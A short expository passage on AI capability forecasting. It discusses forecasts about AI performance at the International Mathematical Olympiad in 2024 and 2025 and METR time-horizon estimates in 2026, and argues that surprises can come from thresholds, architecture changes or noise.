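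But a result can surprise forecasters without being a capability jump, which is a departure from the past trend. Christiano pointed out that there was almost no trend to extend, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. His 8 per cent forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in. A medal is also a threshold, and whether an AI crosses it depends partly on which problems come up that year.

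At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, the models that won gold scored 35. Anyone who saw the 2024 result would have thought gold quite likely the next year.

The architecture changed more than the score did between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 entry combined two specialised programs, one for writing formal proofs and one for geometry, and took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 entries were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and they scored seven points more.

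Noise can also surprise forecasters. In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Two months later, after the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her guess was much too conservative. The November figure, on METR's newer tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original guess.
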